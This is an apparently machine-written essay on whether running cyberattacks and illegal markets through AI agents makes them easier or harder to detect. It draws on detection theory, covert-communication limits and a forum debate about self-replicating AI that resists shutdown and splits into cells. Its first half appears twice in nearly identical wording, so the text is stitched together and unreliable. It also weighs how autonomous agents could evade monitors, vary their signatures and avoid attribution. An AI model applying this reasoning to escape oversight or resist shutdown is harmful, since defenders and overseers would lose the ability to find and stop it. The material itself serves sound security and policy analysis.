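# Does automating malicious operations make them easier or harder to detect?

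## What is being asked, and the two opposed arguments

People who break into computer networks, run illegal online markets or spy for governments have automated parts of their work for decades. Since 2025, some of them have handed most of it to AI agents, language models that choose and carry out many steps of action through software tools. Researchers disagree about whether this makes malicious operations easier or harder to detect. Some expect automation to expose an operation, because software repeats itself and leaves records that an investigator can connect. Others expect automation to protect it, because it avoids the mistakes people make when they get tired, boast or forget procedure.

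Here, an operation is a planned series of malicious actions with one goal, such as an intrusion campaign or an illegal market. Its operator is the person or group that runs it and would be legally responsible for it.

### What "detectable" can mean

The word "detect" can refer to three outcomes. Detection in the strict sense is noticing that some activity is malicious, as when a hospital's technicians see an unknown program encrypting patient files. Linking is establishing that two or more events come from the same source. An analyst who finds the same odd misspelling in malware from two banks has grounds to link the break-ins. Attribution is naming the person, group or state behind an operation, as a prosecutor does when charging a man with running a drug market.

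All of this depends on traces, which are records an action leaves that someone else can later read, such as the line a web server writes to its log when a visitor loads a page. A signature is a trace that recurs across actions and so can be used to link them. For example, a program that waits exactly forty seconds between password guesses leaves that interval in the logs of every company it tries. Operational security (opsec) is the set of habits and procedures an operator uses to avoid leaving identifying information, such as never using a criminal nickname on a personal account.

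Detection, linking and attribution are separate outcomes, and a change that makes one more likely can leave another unchanged or make it less likely. Ten thousand infected computers sending the same spam are easy to detect and, because they run the same program, easy to link, yet their operator may stay anonymous for years. An informant can name an operator before any target has noticed an intrusion. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Ee, Rosen and colleagues expect future attacking systems to treat these outcomes separately too. Such a system might accept detection if it could still reach its objective and avoid attribution. They also expect AI agents to shorten every stage of an attack, which would leave less time to detect it before data is stolen. A later alarm still counts as detection but does the target little good.

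### From scripts to agents

The simplest automation is a script, a program that repeats fixed steps, such as trying a list of passwords against a list of machines. It does only what its author foresaw. A botnet is a network of infected machines that carry out orders, usually sent through a central computer called a command server. The operator still decides what the machines do. Sending the orders leaves traces of its own, and if they all go through one server, defenders who find it can cut off the whole network. Some botnets therefore pass orders from one infected machine to the next, which Ee and colleagues describe as harder to disrupt but slower and more complicated to run.

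An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps. The model only produces text. A program called a harness gives it tools, runs its commands and feeds back the results, so that the model can base its next step on them. The usual definition allows some human involvement. Richoux and Corbett apply the term "AI agent" to wholly or partly autonomous systems that are driven by language models and can act without direct human oversight.

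These are points on a scale. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), a document about defensive software, puts preprogrammed agents with preset responses at one end and systems that plan and learn at the other. Software can work without orders without choosing its own steps. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, could operate on networks with no internet connection and needed no instructions once inside, but its targets and sequence of attack were fixed in advance. An agent could communicate as little and still change its plan. This difference matters because much of the argument that automation makes operations easier to detect rests on repetition, and an agent does not have to repeat itself nearly as exactly as a script does.

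### The argument that automation exposes an operation

The exposure argument starts from the volume of activity. Operators automate to do more, and every additional login, message or scan leaves another trace that somebody can notice. Even if the risk of detection is negligible for one action, it may be substantial over a hundred thousand.

Identical components can also make an automated operation easier to detect. If an operator copies one program, with one configuration, to a hundred places, an investigator who learns to recognise one copy can look for the others. A team of ten people, by contrast, has ten sets of habits. Once the copies are linked, a mistake by one can expose the rest. If one connects to an account in the operator's real name, the police can tie the other ninety-nine to that name too. Ee and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI agents that copy their own weights,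 the large files that hold everything a model has learned. Each unnecessary copy is one more that defenders might find and study for signatures and weaknesses.

Timing can also reveal automation, because software can send requests at perfectly even intervals, react within milliseconds and work through the night. But such timing doesn't show that the software is malicious, since search engines' crawlers and companies' own monitoring programs behave the same way. Timing therefore helps defenders most where nearly all legitimate visitors are human, and it will help less where ordinary people use AI agents to act for them.

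Stored logs support the exposure argument because they can capture an attacker's reasoning, which older kinds of automation did not record. A human intruder's reasoning mostly stays in the intruder's head, but an agent's reasoning and commands pass through the harness as text, and often through the computers of the company that runs the model, where someone can store and read them. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That is the company's judgement in hindsight about agents on its own systems, and no company has the same view of a model that an operator runs privately.

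The last premise is that the operation depends on outside providers, each of which can see part of it from its own vantage point. While the target sees what reaches its network, the model's provider may see the instructions behind it. In an article for Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, contributors to the institute's report discuss a campaign in which, by Anthropic's assessment, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about thirty targets. They write that the group did so even though it risked exposure. A provider that notices strange usage can also close the account, which is why Ee and colleagues call reliance on a commercial model a single point of failure.

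An operator can only partly escape this by running the model independently. Ee and colleagues estimate that the weights of a large, freely downloadable model take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes. That is about five orders of magnitude more than WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware worm, which is already large for malware. Inside a victim's network, files of that size and heavy use of graphics processors would usually be easier to spot than conventional malware. An operator can keep the model outside that network, but must then buy or rent suitable hardware, and the seller or cloud company may see evidence of the operation in place of the model provider.

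Together, these premises mainly concern detection and linking. They apply to attribution only where one of the records leads to a name, for example through a payment or an account registration.

### The argument that automation protects an operation

According to the protection argument, automation protects a criminal group by reducing the number of people who could expose it. Each member can make a mistake, inform on the others, or talk after being arrested. If software takes over the work of nine members out of ten, investigators lose nine people who might have done any of these things. Even good logs may show only what the software did, not who started it.

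Ee and colleagues apply this reasoning to highly autonomous cyber-capable agents: AI systems that could plan and sustain attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. A human operator might prepare the servers for such a system, or restore it after a shutdown. But "relying on human intervention increases attribution risk", they write, and they conclude that the trade-off may favour greater autonomy even when an operator wants to stay in charge. This is a forecast based on reasoning about how such operations would work, and they tentatively expect the systems to appear between 2028 and 2030. It also concerns attribution specifically, and an operation with no human helpers could be just as easy to detect on a target's network.

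Ee and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that automation would remove all the people involved. Cloud companies and financial exchanges often ask for proof of identity. Stolen money may have to pass through money mules, people who receive and forward funds on a criminal's behalf, sometimes without knowing it. A private data centre would need people to choose the site and to install and maintain the machines, and those people might steal the equipment or report what they saw. Automation could thus remove a group's core members but leave it dependent on hired strangers, who have less reason to be loyal.

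The next premise is consistency. Human operators generally know the rules of opsec but break them when they are up late, in a hurry or eager to show off. A program applies its rules the same way every time. However, it also repeats any mistake in those rules, and a procedure that never varies can itself become a signature. AI agents are less consistent because they improvise, and an improvised step can go wrong. Ee and colleagues warn that an agent that tries to modify itself during an operation could expose the operation, and suggest that cautious operators might forbid self-modification.

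The strongest premise, in my reading of the dispute's logic, would be labour.

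## What is being asked, and the two opposed arguments

People who break into computer networks, run illegal online markets or spy for governments have automated parts of their work for decades. Since 2025, some have handed most of it to AI agents, which are language models that choose actions and carry them out with software tools over many steps. Researchers disagree about whether automation makes malicious operations easier or harder to detect. Some expect it to make detection easier, because software repeats the same behavior and leaves records that investigators can connect. Others expect it to make detection harder, because it reduces the role of people, who get tired, boast and forget procedure.

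An operation here is a planned series of malicious actions with one goal, such as an intrusion campaign or an illegal market. Its operator is the person or group that runs it and that a court would hold responsible.

### What "detectable" can mean

"Detect" in this question covers three outcomes. Detection is noticing that activity is malicious, as when a hospital's technicians see an unknown program encrypting patient files. Linking is establishing that two or more events come from the same source. An analyst who finds the same odd misspelling in malware from two banks has grounds to link the break-ins. Attribution is naming the person, group or state behind an operation, as a prosecutor does when charging a particular man with running a drug market.

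All of this depends on traces, the records an action leaves that someone else can later read, such as the line a web server logs when a visitor loads a page. A signature is a trace that recurs across actions, which makes it possible to link them. For example, a program that waits exactly forty seconds between password guesses leaves that interval in the logs of every company it tries. Operational security, or opsec, means the habits and procedures an operator uses to avoid leaving identifying information, such as never using a criminal nickname on a personal account.

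Detecting malicious activity, linking it to related activity and identifying its operator are separate outcomes, and a change that makes one more likely can leave another unaffected or make it less likely. Ten thousand infected computers sending the same spam are easy to detect and, because they run the same program, easy to link, yet their operator may stay anonymous for years. An informant can name an operator before any target has noticed an intrusion. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Ee, Rosen and colleagues expect future attacking systems to treat these outcomes separately too. Such a system might accept detection if it could still reach its objective and avoid attribution. They also expect AI agents to shorten every stage of an attack. Detection after the data has been stolen still counts as detection, but it does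 the target little good.

### From scripts to agents

The simplest automation is a script, a program that repeats fixed steps. It might try a list of passwords against a list of machines, in the same order each time, and it does only what its author foresaw. A botnet is a network of infected machines that carry out orders, which the operator usually sends through a command server. The operator still decides what the machines do. The channel that carries the orders is itself a trace, and if the network relies on a single central server, defenders who find it can cut off the whole network. Some botnets therefore pass orders from one infected machine to the next, which Ee and colleagues describe as harder to disrupt but slower and more complicated to run.

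An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps. Its language model only produces text, so a program called a harness gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results, which the model uses to choose what to do next. The term "agent" allows for human involvement, since Richoux and Corbett apply it to wholly or partly autonomous systems that are driven by language models and can act without direct human oversight.

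These are points on a scale. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), a document about defensive software, puts preprogrammed agents with preset responses at one end and systems that plan and learn at the other. Software can work without orders and still not choose its own steps. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, could operate on networks with no internet connection and needed no instructions once inside, but its developers had fixed its targets and sequence of attack in advance. An agent could communicate just as little and still change its plan. This difference matters to the dispute because much of the argument that automation makes operations easier to detect relies on repetition, and a script repeats itself far more exactly than an agent has to.

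### The argument that automation exposes an operation

The exposure argument begins with volume. Operators automate to do more, and each additional login, message or scan leaves another trace that somebody might notice. Even if the risk of detection is negligible for one action, it may be significant over a hundred thousand.

Automated operations can also be easier to detect because their components are identical. If an operator copies one program, with one configuration, to a hundred places, an investigator who learns to recognise one copy can look for the others, whereas a team of ten people has ten sets of habits. Once the investigator has linked the copies, a mistake in one can expose the operator behind all of them, for example if it connects to an account in the operator's real name. Ee and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI agents that copy their own weights, the large files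 holding everything a model has learned. Each unnecessary copy is one more that defenders might find and study for signatures and weaknesses.

Timing can also reveal automation, because software can send requests at perfectly even intervals, react within milliseconds and work through the night. This premise is weakened by the fact that such timing shows only that a machine is at work. Search engines' crawlers and companies' own monitoring programs behave the same way. Machine timing helps a defender most where nearly all legitimate visitors are human, and it will help less wherever ordinary people use AI agents to act for them.

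Stored logs support the exposure argument in a way that older kinds of automation did not. An agent's commands, and often its written reasoning, pass through the harness as text, whereas a human intruder's reasoning mostly goes unrecorded. In many cases the text also passes through the computers of the company that runs the model, where it can be stored and read. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is OpenAI's judgement in hindsight about its own models, and no company would have the same view of a model that an operator runs privately.

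The last premise is that the operation depends on outside providers, each of which can see part of it. While the target sees what reaches its network, the model's provider may see the instructions behind it. In Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, contributors to the institute's report discuss a campaign in which, by Anthropic's assessment, a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about thirty targets. They note that the group did so despite the risk of exposure. A provider that notices strange usage can also close the account, which is why Ee and colleagues call reliance on a commercial model a single point of failure.

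Running the model independently solves only part of the operator's problem. Ee and colleagues put the weights of a large, freely downloadable model at roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, about 100,000 times the size of the 2017 ransomware worm WannaCry, which was itself large for malware. Inside a victim's network, files that big and heavy use of graphics processors would give defenders clearer signals than conventional malware does, though how much clearer depends on the network. An operator can keep the model outside that network, but then has to own or rent suitable hardware elsewhere, and the seller or cloud company might see signs of the operation, as a model provider might have.

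These premises mainly concern detection and linking. They apply to attribution only where one of the records leads to a name, for example through a payment or an account registration.

### The argument that automation protects an operation

The protection argument is that automation leaves fewer people who could expose the operation. Each member of a criminal group can make a mistake, inform on the others, or talk after being arrested. If software takes over the work of nine members out of ten, investigators lose nine people who might have done any of these things. Even complete logs may show only what the software did, not who started it.

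Ee and colleagues apply this reasoning to what they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, AI systems that could plan and sustain attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without supervision. A human operator might prepare the servers for such a system or restore it after a shutdown. But they write that "relying on human intervention increases attribution risk", and conclude that the trade-off may favour greater autonomy even in operations that humans direct. This is a forecast about systems they tentatively expect between 2028 and 2030, based on reasoning about how such operations would work. It concerns only attribution, and an operation with no human helpers could be just as easy to detect on a target's network.

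Ee and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that automation would remove the need for people. Cloud companies and financial exchanges often ask for proof of identity. Stolen money may have to pass through money mules, people who receive and forward funds for a criminal, sometimes without knowing it. Building a private data centre would require people to choose the site and to install and maintain the machines, and those people might steal the equipment or report what they saw. Automation could thus remove a group's core members while leaving it dependent on hired strangers, who have less reason to be loyal.

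The next premise is consistency. Human operators can know the rules of opsec and still break them late at night, in a hurry, or to show off. A program applies a rule the same way every time, even if the rule is mistaken. A procedure that never varies can also become a signature itself. AI agents complicate the premise because they improvise, and an improvised step can go wrong. Ee and colleagues warn that an agent that tries to modify itself during an operation could give the operation away, and suggest that its deployers might forbid it from trying.

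The premise of cheap labour answers the exposure argument most directly. Keeping the parts of an operation separate takes duplicated work and tedious bookkeeping, and human groups tend to skimp on both. An operator with thousands of tireless agents would have less need to. The protection argument can then hold even if defenders find some part of the operation, because the discovery wouldn't lead them to the rest. Ee and colleagues add that agents may be better than conventional malware at varying their signatures, which would make related attacks harder to link. But the premise depends on parts run by the same model not sharing habits their operator never noticed, and nobody can settle by reasoning alone whether they do.

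### An exchange from 2024

Both arguments appeared in a discussion about AI systems that have no operator. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) asked what would happen if an AI could copy itself from computer to computer, earn the money to pay for them and adapt to attempts to stop it. He thought it would probably be too late to remove such a system once it was loose. The post appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, which shares its discussions with the website LessWrong.

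The AI researcher Richard Ngo disagreed in comments that the forum collects under *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*. He argued that such systems would live at the margins of society, constantly fighting off people trying to find them, and that once they spent large amounts of money they would also have to fool law enforcement. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, answered that they would also command more skilled labour than any human organisation ever had. Ngo replied, "The more labor they have, the more detectable they are". He thought they would be easier to shut down too, because even if nobody could prevent their crimes, it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power.

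Hjalmar Wijk argued that AI agents of about human ability might be difficult to shut down fully. He doubted that anyone could cut off their supply of computing power, since so many suitable processors are untracked and sellers ask few questions. He also imagined the agents working in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with enough labour to devise its own security, so that one cell's failure would be weak evidence that another would fail. He noted that insurgent groups and hacker networks have been very hard to eliminate completely. He did not claim that the agents could take over, and he thought the world could keep them away from most of its processors.

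Neither man offered data, and their claims are more compatible than they sound. Ngo was talking about how visible the whole population of agents would be, and Wijk about whether some of them would escape. Everyone might know that the agents existed, and defenders might destroy most of them, while a few cells went on unnoticed. The two do disagree about how much catching one cell would help defenders catch the next. It may help a great deal if all the cells run copies of one model with the same habits, but not much if their security is unrelated. Wijk's comparison with insurgents is weakest here, because insurgent cells consist of different people.

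### What would count as evidence

The exposure argument gains support if investigators regularly find automated operations through traces of the automation (shared code, machine timing or a provider's records), and find them sooner than comparable operations run by hand. For the argument to extend to attribution, investigators would also have to be able to use those traces to identify who ran the operations.

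Criminals' choices are also evidence. In Arkose Labs' *Account Fraud Harder to Detect as Crime Moves from Bots to Sweatshops*, the company's chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk, describes fraudsters replacing bots with poorly paid human workers, partly because tools for detecting bots have improved. We would expect this if automation made fraud easier to detect. But Arkose Labs sells protection against such fraud, and Gosschalk also cites cheap labour and plentiful stolen passwords, either of which could make human workers attractive on cost alone.

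The protection argument would gain support from cases in which investigators identified an operator through something the software would not have done, such as reusing a personal email address or confiding in a friend, and learned little from the automated parts of the operation. Any conclusion from such cases would have to account for how much of each operation was automated, and for the operations that nobody detected, which leave no case to examine. An operation run by AI agents would provide more direct support if defenders found and shut down several parts, searched them thoroughly, and still could not use them to find the other parts or the person in charge.

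## What probability theory says about repeated and linked actions

The argument that automation exposes an operation rests on the number of actions, while the opposing argument rests on how seldom software makes mistakes. A single formula combines both quantities and shows how many extra actions a given gain in reliability can offset. The slip rates below are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them for real operations.

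### One slip among many actions

Suppose that each action has the same probability p of leaving a trace that gives the operation away. It passes safely with probability 1 − p. If slips are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, all n actions pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one exposing slip is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A human intruder who slips in one action out of fifty (p = 0.02) has a 64% chance of exposure over fifty actions. Software that slips once in 2,000 actions (p = 0.0005) has a 2.5% chance over the same fifty. But operators rarely automate to do the same amount of work. The software's risk rises to 22% at ten times the human workload (500 actions) and 92% at a hundred times (5,000 actions). It equals the human's risk at about 2,020 actions, roughly forty times the human workload, because the software slips one fortieth as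 often.

Whether mistakes are independent matters a great deal here, and automation tends to link them. A tired person makes scattered mistakes, whereas many of a program's mistakes come from its design. In the extreme case, there is a 0.05% chance that the program contains a flaw that exposes it at every step. Any such flaw would show at the first action, so the risk stays at 0.05% whether the program acts fifty times or 5,000 times. Most real flaws probably fall between this case and full independence. They show only in certain conditions, such as an unusual clock setting on the target's machine, and the program is more likely to meet those conditions as it takes more actions. For a given average slip rate, shared flaws of this kind can only lower the chance of at least one slip, so 92% is a ceiling for this software. An AI agent that improvises is probably closer to that ceiling than a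 script is.

### What one discovery is worth

Shared flaws can also cause one exposure to reveal every other campaign. Imagine an operator with 100 campaigns, each with a 2% chance of being exposed on its own. If the campaigns have nothing in common, the operator loses two of them on average. If they share a signature that links them all, the operator loses either none or all 100. The chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, so the expected loss is about 87 campaigns.

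Investigators have an 87% chance of finding at least one campaign in both cases. The expected losses differ only because, in the second case, the shared signature lets investigators use one campaign to find the rest. If the operator divides the campaigns into ten groups of ten that share a signature only within the group, the expected loss falls in between, at about 18 campaigns.

The operator's losses can thus vary by a factor of more than forty depending on how much one captured cell reveals about the others, the point on which Ngo and Wijk disagreed. How much it reveals also depends on the defenders, who need access to the other targets' logs and have to search them before the operator replaces the shared component.

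### How weak evidence adds up

Most traces are inconclusive, so an analyst has to weigh them, although this section has so far treated each trace as either giving the operation away or being harmless. The weight of a trace is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the trace if the activity is malicious divided by the probability of seeing it if the activity is ordinary. For example, if a rare command turns up in 2% of malicious sessions and 1% of ordinary ones, seeing it gives a likelihood ratio of 2, which is weak evidence that the session is malicious. Not seeing it gives a ratio of 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, which is almost no evidence either way.

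When observations are independent, their ratios multiply, or, what comes to the same thing, the logarithms of the ratios add. The average logarithm per observation, when the activity really is malicious, has a name, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For malicious activity with distribution P and ordinary activity with distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

where the sum runs over everything the analyst might observe. For the rare command it comes to 0.0039. Over n sessions the total is n times as large, so 1,000 sessions give 3.9, which corresponds to a typical combined ratio of about 50 to 1. After 2,000 sessions the typical ratio is about 2,500 to 1. Doubling the observations squares the strength of the evidence.

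The same quantity limits how often the best possible detector can miss malicious activity. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) cite a standard result, the Chernoff–Stein lemma, in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. If a defender fixes the false-alarm rate at a small value, the lowest achievable chance of missing the activity shrinks roughly as e^(−nD). Here D is the divergence from ordinary to malicious activity, which differs slightly from the divergence in the opposite direction because the measure is not symmetric.

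This supports the exposure argument better than the slip formula does, because an operation can become detectable through repetition alone, even if it never makes a fatal mistake. But the defender has to know which sessions belong together. If a thousand sessions are spread over a thousand companies, each company sees only one. When the sessions share a visible source, a defender can update the ratio after every event, as some network scan detectors do, instead of waiting for a full sample.

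### Why hidden activity grows more slowly than volume

An operator can respond by making each action look more ordinary, which lowers D. Research on steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking objects such as images, has worked out what the hider must give up to do this. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker considers a sender who spreads a message over many objects and an observer who pools the evidence from all of them. The amount the sender can hide safely grows only as the square root of the number of objects.

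Bash and colleagues proved a similar law for radio. In their model, a sender transmits to a receiver over a noisy channel while a warden listens and tries to detect a signal in the noise. The warden can err by raising a false alarm, with probability α, or by missing a transmission, with probability β. The sender wants to keep α + β close to 1, the value the warden would get by guessing. Under that constraint, the sender can deliver a number of bits proportional to √n over n uses of the channel. If the message grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either the warden detects the signal almost surely or the receiver cannot decode it reliably.

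The square root arises because the divergence grows with the square of the signal's power, while the information sent grows only in proportion to the power. When the signal's power P is small, the divergence per use is approximately P²/(4σ⁴), where σ² is the power of the noise at the warden. Over n uses it is nP²/(4σ⁴), so to hold it constant the sender has to reduce P in proportion to 1/√n. Each use carries an amount of information proportional to P, so the total is proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n. If 10,000 uses can hide 100 units of information, a hundred times as many uses can hide only ten times as much, or 1,000 units.

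The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, and is independent from one use of the channel to the next. It also assumes that the sender and receiver share a long enough secret that the warden lacks. Bash and colleagues proved that the sender can succeed even if the warden knows the statistics of both the noise and the signal. Their proof that a sender who tries to send more will fail requires only a warden who measures average power and compares it with the known noise level, without knowing anything about the sender's code.

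The law applies to intrusions only by analogy, because a radio sender can cut transmission power to a thousandth but an intruder can't perform a thousandth of a login. The reasoning behind the law still applies. Evidence accumulates with every action, so an intruder who takes more actions without becoming detectable has to keep making the average action more ordinary, which reduces the useful work per action.

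In experiments on real images, the safe payload, meaning the amount of data a sender can hide without being caught, has grown faster than theory predicts for an ideal detector. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which the sender and the warden used the same detector. With up to 16,000 images, the safe payload grew as about n^0.85, where n is the number of images. Ten times as many images could thus carry about seven times as much data, where the square-root law would allow about three. The proposed explanation is that hiding data in a fair share of the images barely changes the detector's output. When the sender planned with a different detector from the warden's, the safe payload was generally smaller and grew more slowly, regardless of which of the two had the better detector.

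### When the observer does not know what is normal

All these limits depend on a difference between hidden and ordinary activity. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) gives an exact condition for the square-root law in a broad class of channels. The law holds if the output that the warden sees when nobody is transmitting is not a mixture of the outputs that other inputs produce. If it is such a mixture, a sender can blend real signals so that their overall statistics match silence exactly. The divergence is then zero, and more observations do not help the warden. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) shows that this case is less exceptional than earlier work had treated it. It can arise when the sender has more inputs to choose from than the warden can tell apart.

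Something similar could happen to a defender whose logs are coarse. If the logs record only that a user opened a file, and not which program opened it or why, many different activities produce the same record. Rich data is harder to imitate exactly. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, note that the amount a hider could conceal with perfect imitation would grow in direct proportion to the number of objects. They think such a system is unlikely to be built for complex material like digital media, because neither side knows its statistics perfectly.

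A sender is also harder to detect when the warden is unsure how loud the noise normally is. A slightly raised level could then be a signal or ordinary variation, and listening for longer does not settle which. Earlier researchers had concluded that this uncertainty breaks the square-root law and lets a sender transmit at a steady rate. He, Yan and colleagues (2016) argued in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* that the earlier analysis made hiding look easier than it is, because it assumed the noise level that was worst for the warden. They averaged over the possible levels instead.

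Suppose the true noise could be anywhere from half to twice its nominal level. By their formulas, the worst-case method lets a sender stay hidden with a signal that reaches the warden at almost 1.5 times the nominal noise. If the warden's two error probabilities must instead add up to at least 0.9 on average, the permitted signal is about 0.07 times the nominal noise, one twentieth as strong. So uncertainty about the noise gives the sender a steady rate only if the sender accepts a definite risk of being caught, and that rate shrinks towards zero as the accepted risk does.

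A defender can reduce the uncertainty by accounting for known traffic. In Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, the warden subtracts a best estimate of all public transmissions and then tests what remains. If the warden knows how much the remainder normally varies, the square-root law holds, and the amount a sender can hide is proportional to that variation. Ker (2010), in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, found a parallel to the law for a detector with imperfect information about ordinary material, so imperfect knowledge doesn't necessarily remove the limit.

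In practice, detecting operations run by software depends on how stable the target's normal activity is. The defenders of a payment server that does the same few things all year are in nearly the same position as the theorem's warden. At a company whose staff adopt new AI agents every month, defenders may collect a great deal of data without knowing what to compare it with.

### Why most alarms can be false

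Even when a defender knows exactly what normal activity looks like, most alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose that one session in 100,000 is malicious, and that a detector flags 99% of malicious sessions and 0.1% of ordinary ones. Out of ten million sessions, it flags 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are true.

A flag is strong evidence that activity is malicious, with a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.001, or 990. But the initial odds are about 100,000 to 1 against, so even after a flag they are still about 100 to 1 against. The share of all activity that is malicious is called the base rate, and ignoring it is the base-rate fallacy.

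Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the example of a small computer installation with a few dozen users. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be true. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the ability to recognise attacks, limits such systems. He also doubted that staff would cope. Nobody had studied how people respond to intrusion alarms, but research on the control rooms of power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose all faith in a device long before its alarms are that unreliable.

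A detector may well flag something an automated operation does, but the flag may sit unread among thousands of others. The exposure argument tends not to account for this. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the resulting dilemma, which is that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes a waiting-time policy, a rule for responding to signals without acting immediately on each one.

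Automation can raise or lower the base rate. If attackers use software to multiply their sessions until one in 1,000 of all sessions is malicious, about half of the same detector's alarms are true. If legitimate users' agents instead multiply ordinary traffic tenfold while attacks don't increase, only about one alarm in 1,000 is true. Axelsson expected ordinary records to grow faster than intrusions as computers became faster. Cheap AI agents increase both, so we can't assume his forecast still holds.

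Linking sessions can solve this problem. Suppose a defender can establish that three sessions came from the same source, and the detector flagged all three. If the errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 990³, or about 970 million. This changes the odds that the source is malicious from the same 100,000 to 1 against to about 9,700 to 1 in favour. Two linked flags would bring the probability to 91%.

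The condition about errors is hard to meet. A false alarm usually has a cause, such as a backup program that reads many files at night, and the cause is still there the next night. If a harmless source that has set off the detector once will do so every time, the second and third flags add no information and the probability stays at 1%. If each later session from such a source instead has a 50% chance of setting off the detector again, three flags raise the probability to only about 4%. This matters most for automated sources, because harmless programs repeat their actions as exactly as malicious ones do.

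The defender also has to count the sessions that were not flagged. A harmless source with 1,000 sessions produces one false alarm on average and has an 8% chance of producing three or more, even if the errors are independent. Three flags are therefore strong evidence of an attack if the source had only three sessions, but not if it had 1,000. Linking helps most when the signs differ in kind, such as an odd login time, an unusual program and a payment record, because one innocent explanation is unlikely to account for all of them.

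### People who can talk

None of this yet covers the protection argument's main claim, that fewer people means fewer leaks. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model that does. He wanted to know whether large scientific hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a probability q per year of giving it away, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. In Grimes's formula the chance of exposure within t years is

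L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − q)^N

This is close to the slip formula, with years of membership in place of actions. A group of ten that lasts five years has fifty years of membership in total, which count like fifty actions.

Grimes estimated q from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and the use of unsound forensic methods at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave leak rates of about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% risk of a leak, and about 125 could do so for a century.

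The 2016 formula mishandled shrinking groups because it multiplied the current leak rate by all the years elapsed. In one of Grimes's examples, 5,000 people know a secret, each has a leak rate of 5 in a million, and their number halves every ten years. The formula had the chance of exposure peak at 12% after 14 years and then fall, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. A later paper by Grimes, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, instead adds up the leak rate over time, so the total can never fall. With the same numbers, the risk is about 20% after 14 years and levels off near 30%. An operator who replaces staff with software therefore keeps whatever risk has already built up. Dismissed staff also still know what they did, so the number of people who could leak hardly shrinks.

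The estimates deserve less trust than the formula. Grimes acknowledges that they come only from exposed secrets, which may make leaks look more common than they are. He argues that his generous head counts have the opposite effect, since he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM. His premise that one leak is enough to expose a secret also fits his own cases poorly. FBI whistleblower Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors over five years before the scandal broke. Leaks are also often not independent, because one arrest can give everyone else a reason to talk before the others do.

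Taken literally, the model would make the protection argument unimportant. Ten people running an operation for five years would have a 0.02% risk of a leak at Grimes's lowest rate and about 1.2% at his highest. But he studied employees of public institutions and excluded discovery by outsiders, whereas police can offer members of a criminal group lighter sentences for informing. If each member had a 2% chance per year of giving the group away, ten members would have a 60% chance of exposure over five years, and a lone operator less than 10%. Automating nine of the ten jobs would therefore cut the risk by more than 50 percentage points at the 2% rate, but by only about one point at Grimes's highest rate. Case records are needed to determine which rate is closer to the truth for criminals.

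### Efficiency against security

Counting people ignores the fact that some know far more than others. Criminologists describe a trade-off between efficiency and security in criminal networks, a framework that Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit set out in 2007. Members who deal with each other directly can move goods and settle problems fast, but each can identify more of the others. A network that keeps its members apart loses less when the police arrest one, but it works more slowly.

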